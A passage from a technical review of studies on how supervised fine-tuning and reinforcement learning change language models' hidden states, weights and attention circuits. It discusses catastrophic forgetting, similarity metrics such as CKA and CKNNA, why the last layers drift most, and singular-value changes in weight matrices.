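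CKNNA can be far lower than CKA for the same pair of models. Suppose 1,000 paragraphs form ten tight clusters by topic, and fine-tuning reshuffles the paragraphs within each cluster. CKA stays close to 1 because almost all the variance lies between clusters, but only about one of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours is the same in both models. So a CKNNA of 0.56 is compatible with the CKA of about 0.94 that Zhao and colleagues found in the last layer of OLMo2-32B.

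CKNNA, like CKA, is a poor measure of whether features have been lost, and it does even worse on the same two variations of the four-input example. When $b$ is a third as strong as $a$ and $k=1$, overwriting $b$ changes no input's nearest neighbour, so CKNNA is 1 even though a feature is gone. Swapping the strengths of $a$ and $b$ keeps both features but changes every nearest neighbour, so CKNNA is 0.

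Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what further SFT does to a chat model, which may differ from what the first round does to a base model. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't report $k$, the layer or the number of paragraphs.

Other studies also found that RL moves representations little. *PRISM* (2026) compared mean-pooled hidden states before and after RL in three models, on three kinds of text, and found a linear CKA above 0.998 in every case. Mid-training had reshaped the geometry. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) followed hidden states from the prompt to a candidate answer. RL left these paths largely within the region the base model already used, while SFT moved them to another region, and RL after SFT did not bring them back. SFT and RL can also move effective rank in opposite directions, as they did in the Tülu models. *Mitigating Forgetting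 Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer.

Still, RL does cause some drift. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured it with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions. The overlap between the features active before and after RL (shared features divided by features active in either model) fell smoothly to 0.716. With 32 active features per token, that would mean about 27 were shared. The autoencoder left over half the variance unexplained, so it may have missed other changes.

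### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far training moves the model's outputs. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the same for the trained model.

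RL trains on answers that the model already produces. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time. The closest model that is always right keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest, and its divergence from the starting model is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. A model that always gave one particular correct answer, to which the starting model assigned a probability of one in a million, would have a divergence of 13.8. SFT on another model's answers can move the model towards such unlikely answers, because the loss doesn't favour the correct answers the model would have written itself.

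Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution. The proof, like the numbers above, uses the divergence with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ swapped. They found this version slightly less predictive than the best one.

They tested the explanation on a small image network with two tasks, recognising clothes and naming any digit with the same parity as the one shown. They then trained it further on the digits alone, which can be labelled correctly in many ways. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Across methods and settings, forgetting of the clothes task followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the digits, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71.

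They also worked out which always-correct digit labels were closest to the starting network's own predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. On the chemistry task, RL without a penalty for wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, and an offline method with such a penalty behaved like SFT.

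These results suggest that the difference comes from the source of the answers, since SFT's loss could match or beat RL when the answers suited the model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which SFT learns the teacher's preferences among equally correct answers and RL doesn't. This drift in style is enough to make SFT forget more than RL. But Shenfeld and colleagues report CKNNA only for ordinary SFT and RL, so we can only infer that better-matched answers would also have preserved the hidden states.

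### How the training data changes the drift

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the data matters. The team trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a true base model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with RL and the other two with SFT on correct answers written by Qwen3-32B. The answers included a long reasoning trace for one SFT copy but not for the other.

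To measure drift, they project each layer's hidden states onto the first two principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and take the average position. If $m_{i,1}$ and $m_{i,2}$ are the two coordinates of that average in layer $i$, and a superscript 0 marks the base model, the shift over $L$ layers is

$$d = \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(m_{i,1}-m^0_{i,1},\; m_{i,2}-m^0_{i,2}\big)\Big\|$$

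This measure is mean shift restricted to two directions, and it misses the same changes. Movements in opposite directions in different layers also cancel, and layers whose hidden states have large norms contribute most. Readers can therefore compare models within either column of shifts in the table, but can't compare shifts between the two columns.

| Model | Shift on mathematics | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Mathematics score | Non-reasoning score |
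|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT, answers without reasoning | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| SFT, answers with reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

RL moved the average least in every case, but the largest difference was between the two SFT models. Although they had the same base model, questions and teacher, one moved three times as far as the other on the non-reasoning tasks, which include conversation and following instructions.

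Released models show a similar spread. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with three descendants, using 100 questions about medical procedure codes and 100 statements of the answers. They computed the cosine similarity between each descendant's last-token hidden state and the base model's at every layer, then averaged the results.

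| Model | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled on DeepSeek R1's answers | 0.808 | 0.892 |

Distillation here means SFT on a stronger model's reasoning traces. The distilled model's representations of the questions were least similar to the base model's at layer 36 of 64, with a cosine similarity of 0.634, whereas the other two models diverged most at the last layer.

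Zhang and colleagues note that the released recipes may combine several kinds of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT or RL. They also didn't centre the hidden states. The questions differ only in the code, so much of the drop could come from adding the same vector to every question's hidden state, perhaps one marking that a long chain of reasoning comes next. The gap between the distilled and instruct models is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the distilled model represents the codes differently.

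The best-supported explanation for why some SFT datasets disrupt a model more than others is that their text is further from what the model would write itself. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 datasets of equal length. The further the model's outputs shifted, the more it forgot outside mathematics, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between output shift and change in score. They then trained the model on three versions of the answers to the same mathematics problems: DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, only R1's final solution, or the model's own correct solution. Forgetting increased steadily with distance from the model's own writing, and training on its own solutions improved its mathematics while preserving its coding.

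Forgetting also depends on the match between teacher and student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the teacher's own family. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts one continuation but the training answer contains another. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

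The intensity of training also matters. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that mild SFT taught a skill efficiently, while aggressive SFT could harm unrelated abilities and even the target task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting, with comparable results on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, so gentler training might have given a CKNNA well above 0.56.

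More data can also help SFT generalize. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse than RL, even when an RL-trained copy of the same model had written the answers. With about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used, SFT matched RL. The best mixture, with 90% of answers from the RL-trained copy and 10% from a stronger model, beat RL.

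Most of these studies measured outputs and test scores, so they are only indirect evidence for the same claim about hidden states. Quoting any single number as the drift that SFT causes would be misleading, given these studies and the results of Huan and Zhang and their colleagues.

### Which attention heads stay in use

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to chemistry questions and looked for drift in its circuits, the sets of components that produce a given behaviour. The method pairs a question with an altered version, such as one with the answer options swapped. It then replaces the outputs of some attention heads on the original question with their outputs on the altered one, and searches for a small set of heads that is enough to change the answer to match the altered question.

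In the starting model, this circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68%. In the runs with the highest chemistry scores, SFT kept 59.0% of the original heads and RL kept 72.5%. At low scores the two methods kept about the same share, which again suggests that SFT does little damage until training is intensive.

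The circuits are so large that even randomly chosen heads would overlap substantially with the original circuit. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of it on average, and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. SFT's overlap is therefore only 6 percentage points above chance, compared with 17 for RL. Either SFT rebuilt the circuit almost completely, or the search finds rather different heads each time it runs. Repeating the search on the unchanged starting model would show how much the results vary between runs.

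The circuit also belongs to the new task, so one might expect it to change as the model learns chemistry. That change reveals little about the heads that support the forgotten skills.

The RL model started from the SFT checkpoint, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The higher overlap therefore suggests that RL restored some heads that SFT had taken out of use. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found a matching recovery in test scores. This seems to conflict with *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, where RL left the hidden states in the region to which SFT had moved them. However, a model could start using old heads again without its hidden states moving back to where they were before SFT.

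### Whether drift explains forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues interpret catastrophic forgetting as a sign of the representational shift after SFT, but their experiments give only modest support for this. In the image network, the change in hidden activations predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.96 for the KL divergence, and SFT and RL followed different curves. The activation changes may have predicted forgetting less well partly because they were measured as plain distances, which grow when fine-tuning rotates the features without losing any. CKNNA might have predicted forgetting better, but they didn't test it as a predictor.

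In the study by Huan and colleagues, the distance that training moved a model's hidden states did not track its scores. On non-reasoning tasks, SFT with reasoning traces and RL moved the average hidden state almost the same distance (38.2 and 36.9), but their scores were 32 points apart. SFT without reasoning moved it three times as far and scored 8 points higher than SFT with reasoning. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the distilled model drifted furthest from the base but still answered more of the medical-code questions correctly (37.5% compared with 22.1%).

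The KL divergence rule that Shenfeld and colleagues propose also has a possible counterexample. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports that the RL model forgot less than the SFT model despite a larger divergence from the starting model. But the paper measures divergence on the old tasks, while the rule concerns divergence on the new task.

Some of what these studies count as forgetting is probably a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of ability. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on reasoning traces scored 2.3 on HaluEval, a test of spotting invented facts where guessing yes or no would score about 50. One of the SFT models of Hou and colleagues scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models no longer answer in the form the test requires. When Huan and colleagues asked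 for a resignation email, the SFT model filled its response with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem.

Drift and forgetting could easily have a common cause, since training on answers unlike the model's own changes both the hidden states and the outputs. To separate them, an experiment would have to limit how far the hidden states move while letting the outputs change as before. Earlier work reviewed by Shenfeld and colleagues found that penalties on feature change reduce forgetting, but these penalties also tend to limit changes in the outputs.

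The length of training may determine which explanation applies. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that outputs adapt quickly to restricted data, while the representations behind the suppressed behaviour erode slowly as noise from the weight updates accumulates. For a while, the model no longer shows a skill but still has most of what it needs to perform it. Representational drift would therefore explain little of the forgetting in short runs and much more in very long ones.

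## Why the last layers change most

In almost every comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the hidden states differ most near the output. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports an extreme case. In a 27-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning perturbed the representations of emotions by 0.006 at layer 43, 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45, the last. If the final two layers are excluded, the top third of the model changed less than the bottom third.

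Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT overwrites pre-trained features in the top layers, which would mean that it displaces representations in that part of the model. But there are at least two more ordinary explanations for why the last layers change most. Training might make larger weight updates in those layers, or their representations might change because earlier layers changed.

### Weight change and next-token readout in OLMo 2

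To connect the hidden states with the training that changed them, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on a separate downstream dataset and measured how far each layer's attention weights moved:

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W}\|W_s - W_b\|_F^2}$$

The sum runs over the layer's four attention matrices, and $W_b$ and $W_s$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. In the 13B model, the change is about 0.05 in the early layers, rises steadily after the midpoint and passes 0.10 in the last layer. The change in weights has a correlation of −0.79 with the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned hidden states, so the layers whose weights changed most tend to be those whose hidden states changed most.

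This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers aren't independent observations and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate. For example, a quantity proportional to depth and one proportional to its sixth power have a correlation of about 0.78, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The two increases also differ in size. The weight change roughly doubles from the bottom layer to the top, whereas the mean shift, apparently in the same model, grows more than twelvefold over the last five layers.

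They also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's hidden state. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy stays below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, climbs past 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14, then falls to 0.52 at the final layer. They connect this climb with the emergence of task adaptation.

Accuracy also rises across the layers before fine-tuning, though. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied the output matrix to every layer of four models (the logit lens) before and after full fine-tuning on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The early layers did worse than the later ones both times, and fine-tuning improved the readout mostly in the later layers. Low accuracy in the early layers probably means that their hidden states aren't yet in the form the output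 matrix expects. These layers may still contain useful features, since the probes that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained for sentiment did best in the middle of the model.

### Whether gradients fade on the way down

Zhao and colleagues tentatively explain the pattern by fading gradients. The training signal is strongest at the output, they suggest, and weakens as backpropagation carries it down, so the late layers take large updates while the early ones behave almost as if frozen. If $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of that layer's output with respect to its input, then

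$$g_{\ell-1} = J_\ell^\top g_\ell$$

*LAARA* (2026) uses this relation to argue that gradients do not grow towards the early layers. It assumes $\|J_\ell\| \le \beta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ bounds the weights and $\beta$ bounds the slope of the activation function. If $\beta\gamma$ is below 1, the gradient must shrink at every layer as it propagates backwards.

The residual stream makes this a poor description of current language models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes their standard design, in which each sublayer normalises its input and adds its output to the stream:

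$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell))$$

When a layer adds an update to its input, the derivative is the identity matrix plus a correction, and the identity part passes the gradient directly to the earliest layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) attributes vanishing gradients in early layers to an older design, used in BERT, that normalises after the addition. OLMo 2's normalisation is unusual but keeps this direct path.

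Measured gradients also count against the explanation. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, computed the gradient of the SFT loss for the attention matrices of five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. When the responses contained detailed reasoning, the gradients were of similar size in every layer. When the responses were short, the gradients were larger in the earlier layers, the opposite of the fading that the explanation predicts. For example, when Qwen2-1.5B was trained on answers to algebra questions without reasoning, the gradients of the value matrices differed between neighbouring layers by an average of 37.3 in the early part of the model and 3.9 in the last part. With detailed reasoning, the differences were 1.15 and 0.33.

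The optimiser further weakens the link between gradient size and step size. AdamW, which is the usual choice for fine-tuning, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

If every gradient in a layer were ten times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ would both be ten times smaller and the step would hardly change, unless the gradients were so tiny that $\epsilon$ mattered. The total weight change does depend on whether the gradients agree from step to step. In the last layers, they may keep pointing the same way, so that the updates add up, while in lower layers the updates partly cancel. That could produce the rise in weight change that Zhao and colleagues found, but they report no gradient measurements that would test it.

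### Giving every layer the same step size

Billa tested whether larger steps near the output explain the pattern. The study covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters: BERT-style encoders, GPT-style decoders, a state-space model and a recurrent network. Billa used Procrustes distance and CKA to compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the last layer. In 189 of the 190 runs with standard training, a straight line fitted to the seven values had a positive slope, meaning that change increased toward the output.

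"Standard" covers five training set-ups, and two of them train the top layers more than the bottom ones by design. One freezes the bottom half of the layers. The other lowers the learning rate by 5% per layer going down, so the bottom layer of a 24-layer model learns at about 31% of the top layer's rate. These two set-ups account for 76 of the 190 runs. The slope was positive in 113 of the other 114 runs, so the pattern doesn't depend on these two set-ups.

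The slope can be positive even when the middle layers change more than the last one. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to two noisy copies of the same sentence and different vectors to different sentences. The slope was 0.418, but the Procrustes distance was about 1.18 in the middle and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was positive because the layer nearest the input barely changed.

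The equal-step control rescales every layer's update after each AdamW step so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 10^{-3}$$

The direction of the update stays the same. If late layers change more only because their update steps are larger, the slope should disappear. The table shows the results for language modelling (predicting masked words for BERT and the next token for the others).

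| Model | How attention and MLP are arranged | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | One after the other | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | One after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | In parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | In parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | One after the other | 0.219 | 0.099 |
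| Pythia-1.4B | In parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The small models that run attention and the MLP in sequence kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 model-objective combinations. Those that run them in parallel kept a clear slope in only 2 of 8, both in CodeGen. Billa first interpreted this to mean that sequential models have their own depth structure, while the pattern in parallel models is due more to step size.

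Results from the larger models don't support that division. The order reverses at 1.3–1.4 billion parameters, though Billa describes the gap as narrowing. OPT is ahead of Pythia by 0.296 at the small size and behind it by 0.166 at the larger one. With only one equal-step run per large model, it's hard to say whether this is an effect of scale or a difference between these particular models.

The result also depended on the training objective. With SimCSE, the equal-step control reduced GPT-2's slope from 0.849 to −0.006, and the slope disappeared in all four decoders. Billa suggests that objectives such as SimCSE give the early layers almost no gradient, so the control enlarges updates that are mostly noise until they match those of the other layers. The slope could therefore disappear because step size had caused it, or because the control scrambled the early layers.

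The control also made most models change far more overall. Billa chose the ratio to keep the total change comparable with standard training, but in Pythia-160m the distance at 40% depth rose from 0.088 to 0.956. If each step moved the weights by a thousandth of their length in a random direction, 15,625 steps would leave them about 12.5% of their length from where they started ($10^{-3}\times\sqrt{15{,}625}$), and further if the steps tended to point the same way. That is a large change for fine-tuning. Although Pythia's slope is zero, the distance still varies with depth, climbing from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 and falling back to 0.48 at the output.

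### One measurement carries much of the result

The contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia depends heavily on the last of the seven depths. In GPT-2's standard language-modelling run, the distance is 0.147 at 90% depth and 0.795 at the last layer. Refitting the line to Billa's published values without the last layer gives GPT-2 slopes of about 0.09 with standard training and 0.11 with equal steps, and Pythia-160m slopes of about 0.04 and 0.25. By that measure, Pythia keeps its slope more convincingly than GPT-2 does, though its distance still rises and then falls with depth.

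The last value may be misleading. Billa loaded the models with Hugging Face's software, which by default applies a final normalisation to a decoder's last hidden state but not to the earlier ones. If the measurements used those outputs, the last value isn't comparable with the other six. Mean pooling could make this worse, because the first token's unusually large activations may dominate the average in the middle layers and hide changes in the other tokens. OPT-125m looks like an example. In all 20 of its standard runs, the CKA change is 0.000 at the first six depths and between about 0.05 and 0.20 at the seventh, whatever the objective.

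BERT is less exposed to the problem because it normalises after every sublayer. Its distance rises gradually, from 0.07 to 0.33 with standard training and from 0.29 to 0.51 with equal steps. This is probably the study's cleanest evidence that change in the later layers doesn't depend on larger steps there. BERT's design is also the one where one would most expect gradients to fade.

Billa used Wikipedia sentences rather than instruction data in all 240 runs, so the language-modelling runs on decoders amount to a little more pre-training. This limits what we can learn from them about SFT, but makes them a useful baseline. GPT-2's last layer ended with a CKA of only 0.40 to the original, even though the model hadn't learned a new task. A large change in that layer therefore can't by itself show that instructions have displaced older features.

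In 8 of 9 models, the slope tended to be steeper for objectives that differed more from pre-training. Billa measured this difference by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produce at the last layer before any fine-tuning. SFT keeps the next-token loss, so it is probably closer to the language-modelling runs than to the SimCSE runs, though its text can be very different from Wikipedia.

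### Drift that builds up towards the output

Equalising the steps removes one cause of late change but leaves another in place. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ in the base model and $F_\ell$ the correction that the layer adds. With primes for the fine-tuned model, the drift $D_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$ is

$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} + \big[F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[F'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})\big]$$

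The change in a layer's output after fine-tuning is the sum of three parts: the change the residual stream carries up from earlier layers, the old layer's response to its changed input, and the effect of changes to the layer's own weights. CKA and Procrustes distance compare whole hidden states, so they can't separate the three. If each layer enlarged the drift it received by 5%, a change at the first layer of a 64-layer model would be about 22 times larger at the last, even if fine-tuning had changed no weights in between.

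*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of this in a real model. One of its methods stores new information in a lookup memory that a 48-layer model reads at layer 2, whereas LoRA changes every layer directly. With the memory, drift stayed below 10% up to layer 25 and grew mainly in the last third of the network. On mathematics, the input to the last layer's MLP block had drifted by 22.2% and its output by 74.5%. But later layers don't always add to drift. With one form of LoRA, it fell from 139% at layer 36 to 100% at layer 48.

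*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found something similar after training small, selected subsets of LoRA parameters. Most of these parameters were in the lower layers, but the tokens decoded from the hidden states with the logit lens changed most in the later layers. The location of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to where its effect will appear. Its size is also a poor guide to how much effect it will have, since random subsets whose weights changed by a similar amount had almost no effect on the predictions.

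Late layers can drift even when early layers don't change. When Billa froze the bottom half of GPT-2, the distance at the last layer was 0.756, compared with 0.795 when every layer could learn. In the emotion study, the pattern of shifts across emotions in the early layers barely correlated with the pattern in the late layers (−0.09 to 0.14). The correlations should have been much higher if the late shifts were just enlarged copies of the early ones.

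A simpler constraint may explain why such different routes lead to the same place. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix $W_U$ and the final normalisation alone, the model's scores for the next token change by

$$z' - z = W_U\,(h'_L - h_L)$$

where $h_L$ is the last hidden state after normalisation. A model can't answer differently unless this state changes. No such requirement applies to layer 10 or layer 30. Preservation therefore predicts late change just as displacement does, because a model that keeps all its old features but uses them differently still has to end up with different scores.

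### Studies that point to the middle layers

Two studies of Llama 2 place the important changes in much lower layers, largely because they address a different question. In *Layer by Layer: Uncovering Where Multi-Task Learning Happens*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) used LoRA to train one 7B model on more than 60 tasks together, and a separate specialist model on each task. At every layer, they used CKA to compare each specialist's last-token hidden states with those of the base model and those of the multi-task model.

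The base model generally resembled the specialists less in the higher layers. This is the familiar late drift, since each specialist had started as a copy of the base model. The multi-task model behaved differently in three groups of layers:

- **Layers 1–9 (shared).** On many tasks, it resembled the specialists less than the base model did, which suggests that training on many tasks had made these layers more general.
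- **Layers 10–15 (transition).** Its hidden states became almost identical to those of the specialists.
- **Layers 16–32 (refinement).** The similarity stayed high, with smaller adjustments up to the output.

From the transition layers onward, it also took more principal components to account for 99% of the variance in the multi-task model than in the base model, whereas compression would have lowered that number.

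This map shows where a general model comes to resemble a specialist, not where it changed most from its starting point. The high CKA may also be easy to reach on a task with two possible answers, because much of the variance at the last token could lie along the direction that separates them. Any two models that answer correctly would then look alike. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen found no separate transition layers on seven tasks that the model hadn't been trained on, so the three groups of layers aren't a fixed property of Llama 2.

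Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict the important layers before fine-tuning. They computed the average CKA between each layer and its neighbours in the original model. A low value marks a change point, where the structure of the hidden states changes abruptly from one layer to the next. After fine-tuning, they restored the original weights of a few consecutive layers at a time and measured the loss on test data. They call a layer critical if restoring its group raises the loss sharply.

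In five chat models fine-tuned on five datasets, the layers with the lowest CKA to their neighbours were usually the critical ones, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the change points lay between layers 8 and 14, close to the transition layers in the multi-task map. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues call the critical layers data-oblivious because the ranking of layers was fairly consistent across datasets.

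For the Llama-2-7B base model, however, the correlations were only between −0.31 and 0.15. This is a serious limitation, because SFT is mainly used to turn base models into assistants. Perhaps earlier post-training gives chat models a structure that further fine-tuning reuses. Consistent with this idea, removing the strongest principal component at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat preserved the meaning of 87% of the answers, and the most common change was in the template around the answer, such as an opening "Sure!".

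Liu, Hsiung and colleagues tested how much a fine-tuned model depends on each layer's new weights. They say that critical layers undergo the most significant modifications, but their test doesn't measure the size of the changes. The model could depend heavily on a small change in a middle layer and very little on a large change near the output.

Other evidence suggests that the layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found that weight change grew toward the upper layers, but its correlation with accuracy gains was highest about 60% of the way up. Li, Sen and colleagues found the largest representational changes in roughly the last tenth of their models. They then estimated how much the output depended on each connection between components, using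 the gradient and the change in activations when the relevant information was removed from the prompt. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which weren't necessarily the ones that had changed most. They measured change in attention patterns for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence about hidden states.

### Whether the top layers lose old features

The better evidence for overwriting comes from probes. According to Billa's review of earlier work, Durrani and colleagues (2021) probed three pre-trained transformers and found that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers before fine-tuning but confined to the lower layers afterwards. We would expect this result if fine-tuning displaced that knowledge from the top layers. Billa also cites Ramasesh and colleagues (2021), who used CKA to argue that deeper layers are disproportionately responsible for catastrophic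 forgetting.

These results may not fully carry over to SFT. A classifier only has to produce a label, so its last layers can lose grammatical information with little effect on its performance. A chat model still has to select each word of its answer from the whole vocabulary, which requires grammar. Even in BERT, Merchant and colleagues' linguistic probes lost little accuracy after fine-tuning.

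SFT doesn't always compress representations near the output either. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) studied hyperfitting, which means training a model on a very small dataset until its training loss is almost zero. The effective dimension of the hidden states rose by about 81 at the last layer, but fell slightly in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed. Hyperfitting is more extreme than typical SFT, but if SFT always compressed features at the output, one would expect to see it here.

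Zhao and colleagues don't test their claim of overwriting with probes for old features, and their account is inconsistent. In one passage they suggest that the new knowledge doesn't displace the old and resides mainly in the middle layers. One could settle the question for the top layers by training new probes for the same features at every layer of both the base and fine-tuned models. The base model is needed for comparison because pre-training may already have made some features hard to read near the output. Probing the lower layers would show whether a feature that has vanished from layer 64 might still be readable at, say, layer 50.

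## What changes in the singular values and singular vectors of the weights

Fine-tuning might strengthen or weaken operations that a layer already performs, or it might connect the layer's inputs to its outputs in new ways. Several teams have tried to distinguish these possibilities by applying the singular value decomposition to the weight matrices. They broadly agree that fine-tuning leaves the singular values almost unchanged, apart from some uniform scaling, and mainly changes the singular vectors. A small random update would produce much the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence for preservation.

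### Routes through a weight matrix

Each layer of a typical current model has seven large weight matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP. A matrix $W$ turns an input vector $h$ into

$$Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$.

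The singular values of the weights can stay the same while fine-tuning severely compresses the hidden states, because the spectrum of the hidden states also depends on the input text. Suppose a weight matrix scales the first input axis by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 10 along those axes. The outputs then vary equally in both directions, and their effective rank is 2. If fine-tuning swaps the two input directions, so that the matrix scales the first axis by 0.1 and the second by 1, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Their effective rank falls to 1.001, although the singular values of the matrix are still 1 and 0.1.

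### Uniform scaling and a shared rotation

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) compared four base models with their official instruct versions and with "reasoning" versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long worked answers. They divided each singular value of the tuned model by the base model's singular value of the same rank. Within each type of weight matrix, this ratio was nearly constant across layers and across the largest 90% of the singular values.

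| Base model | Instruct: attention output | Instruct: other matrices | Reasoning: attention output | Reasoning: other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.90–0.91 | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

As a reference, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pre-training data. Those ratios averaged 0.63 to 0.73 and varied far more within each type of matrix.

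The singular vectors changed too, but the input and output sides turned together. If $Q$ is the rotation that both sides share and $\alpha$ the scaling factor, the fine-tuned matrix is approximately

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top$$

He and Cao treat this as a basic law of post-training, in which the shared rotation keeps the meanings learned in pre-training intact. There is a duller explanation. Let $P = U^\top \Delta W\, V$ be the weight update written in the base model's singular directions. For a small update, standard perturbation theory gives the angles by which routes $i$ and $j$ mix on the output side and on the input side:

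$$\theta^U_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_jP_{ij}+\sigma_iP_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2-\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \theta^V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_iP_{ij}+\sigma_jP_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2-\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \theta^U_{ij}-\theta^V_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}$$

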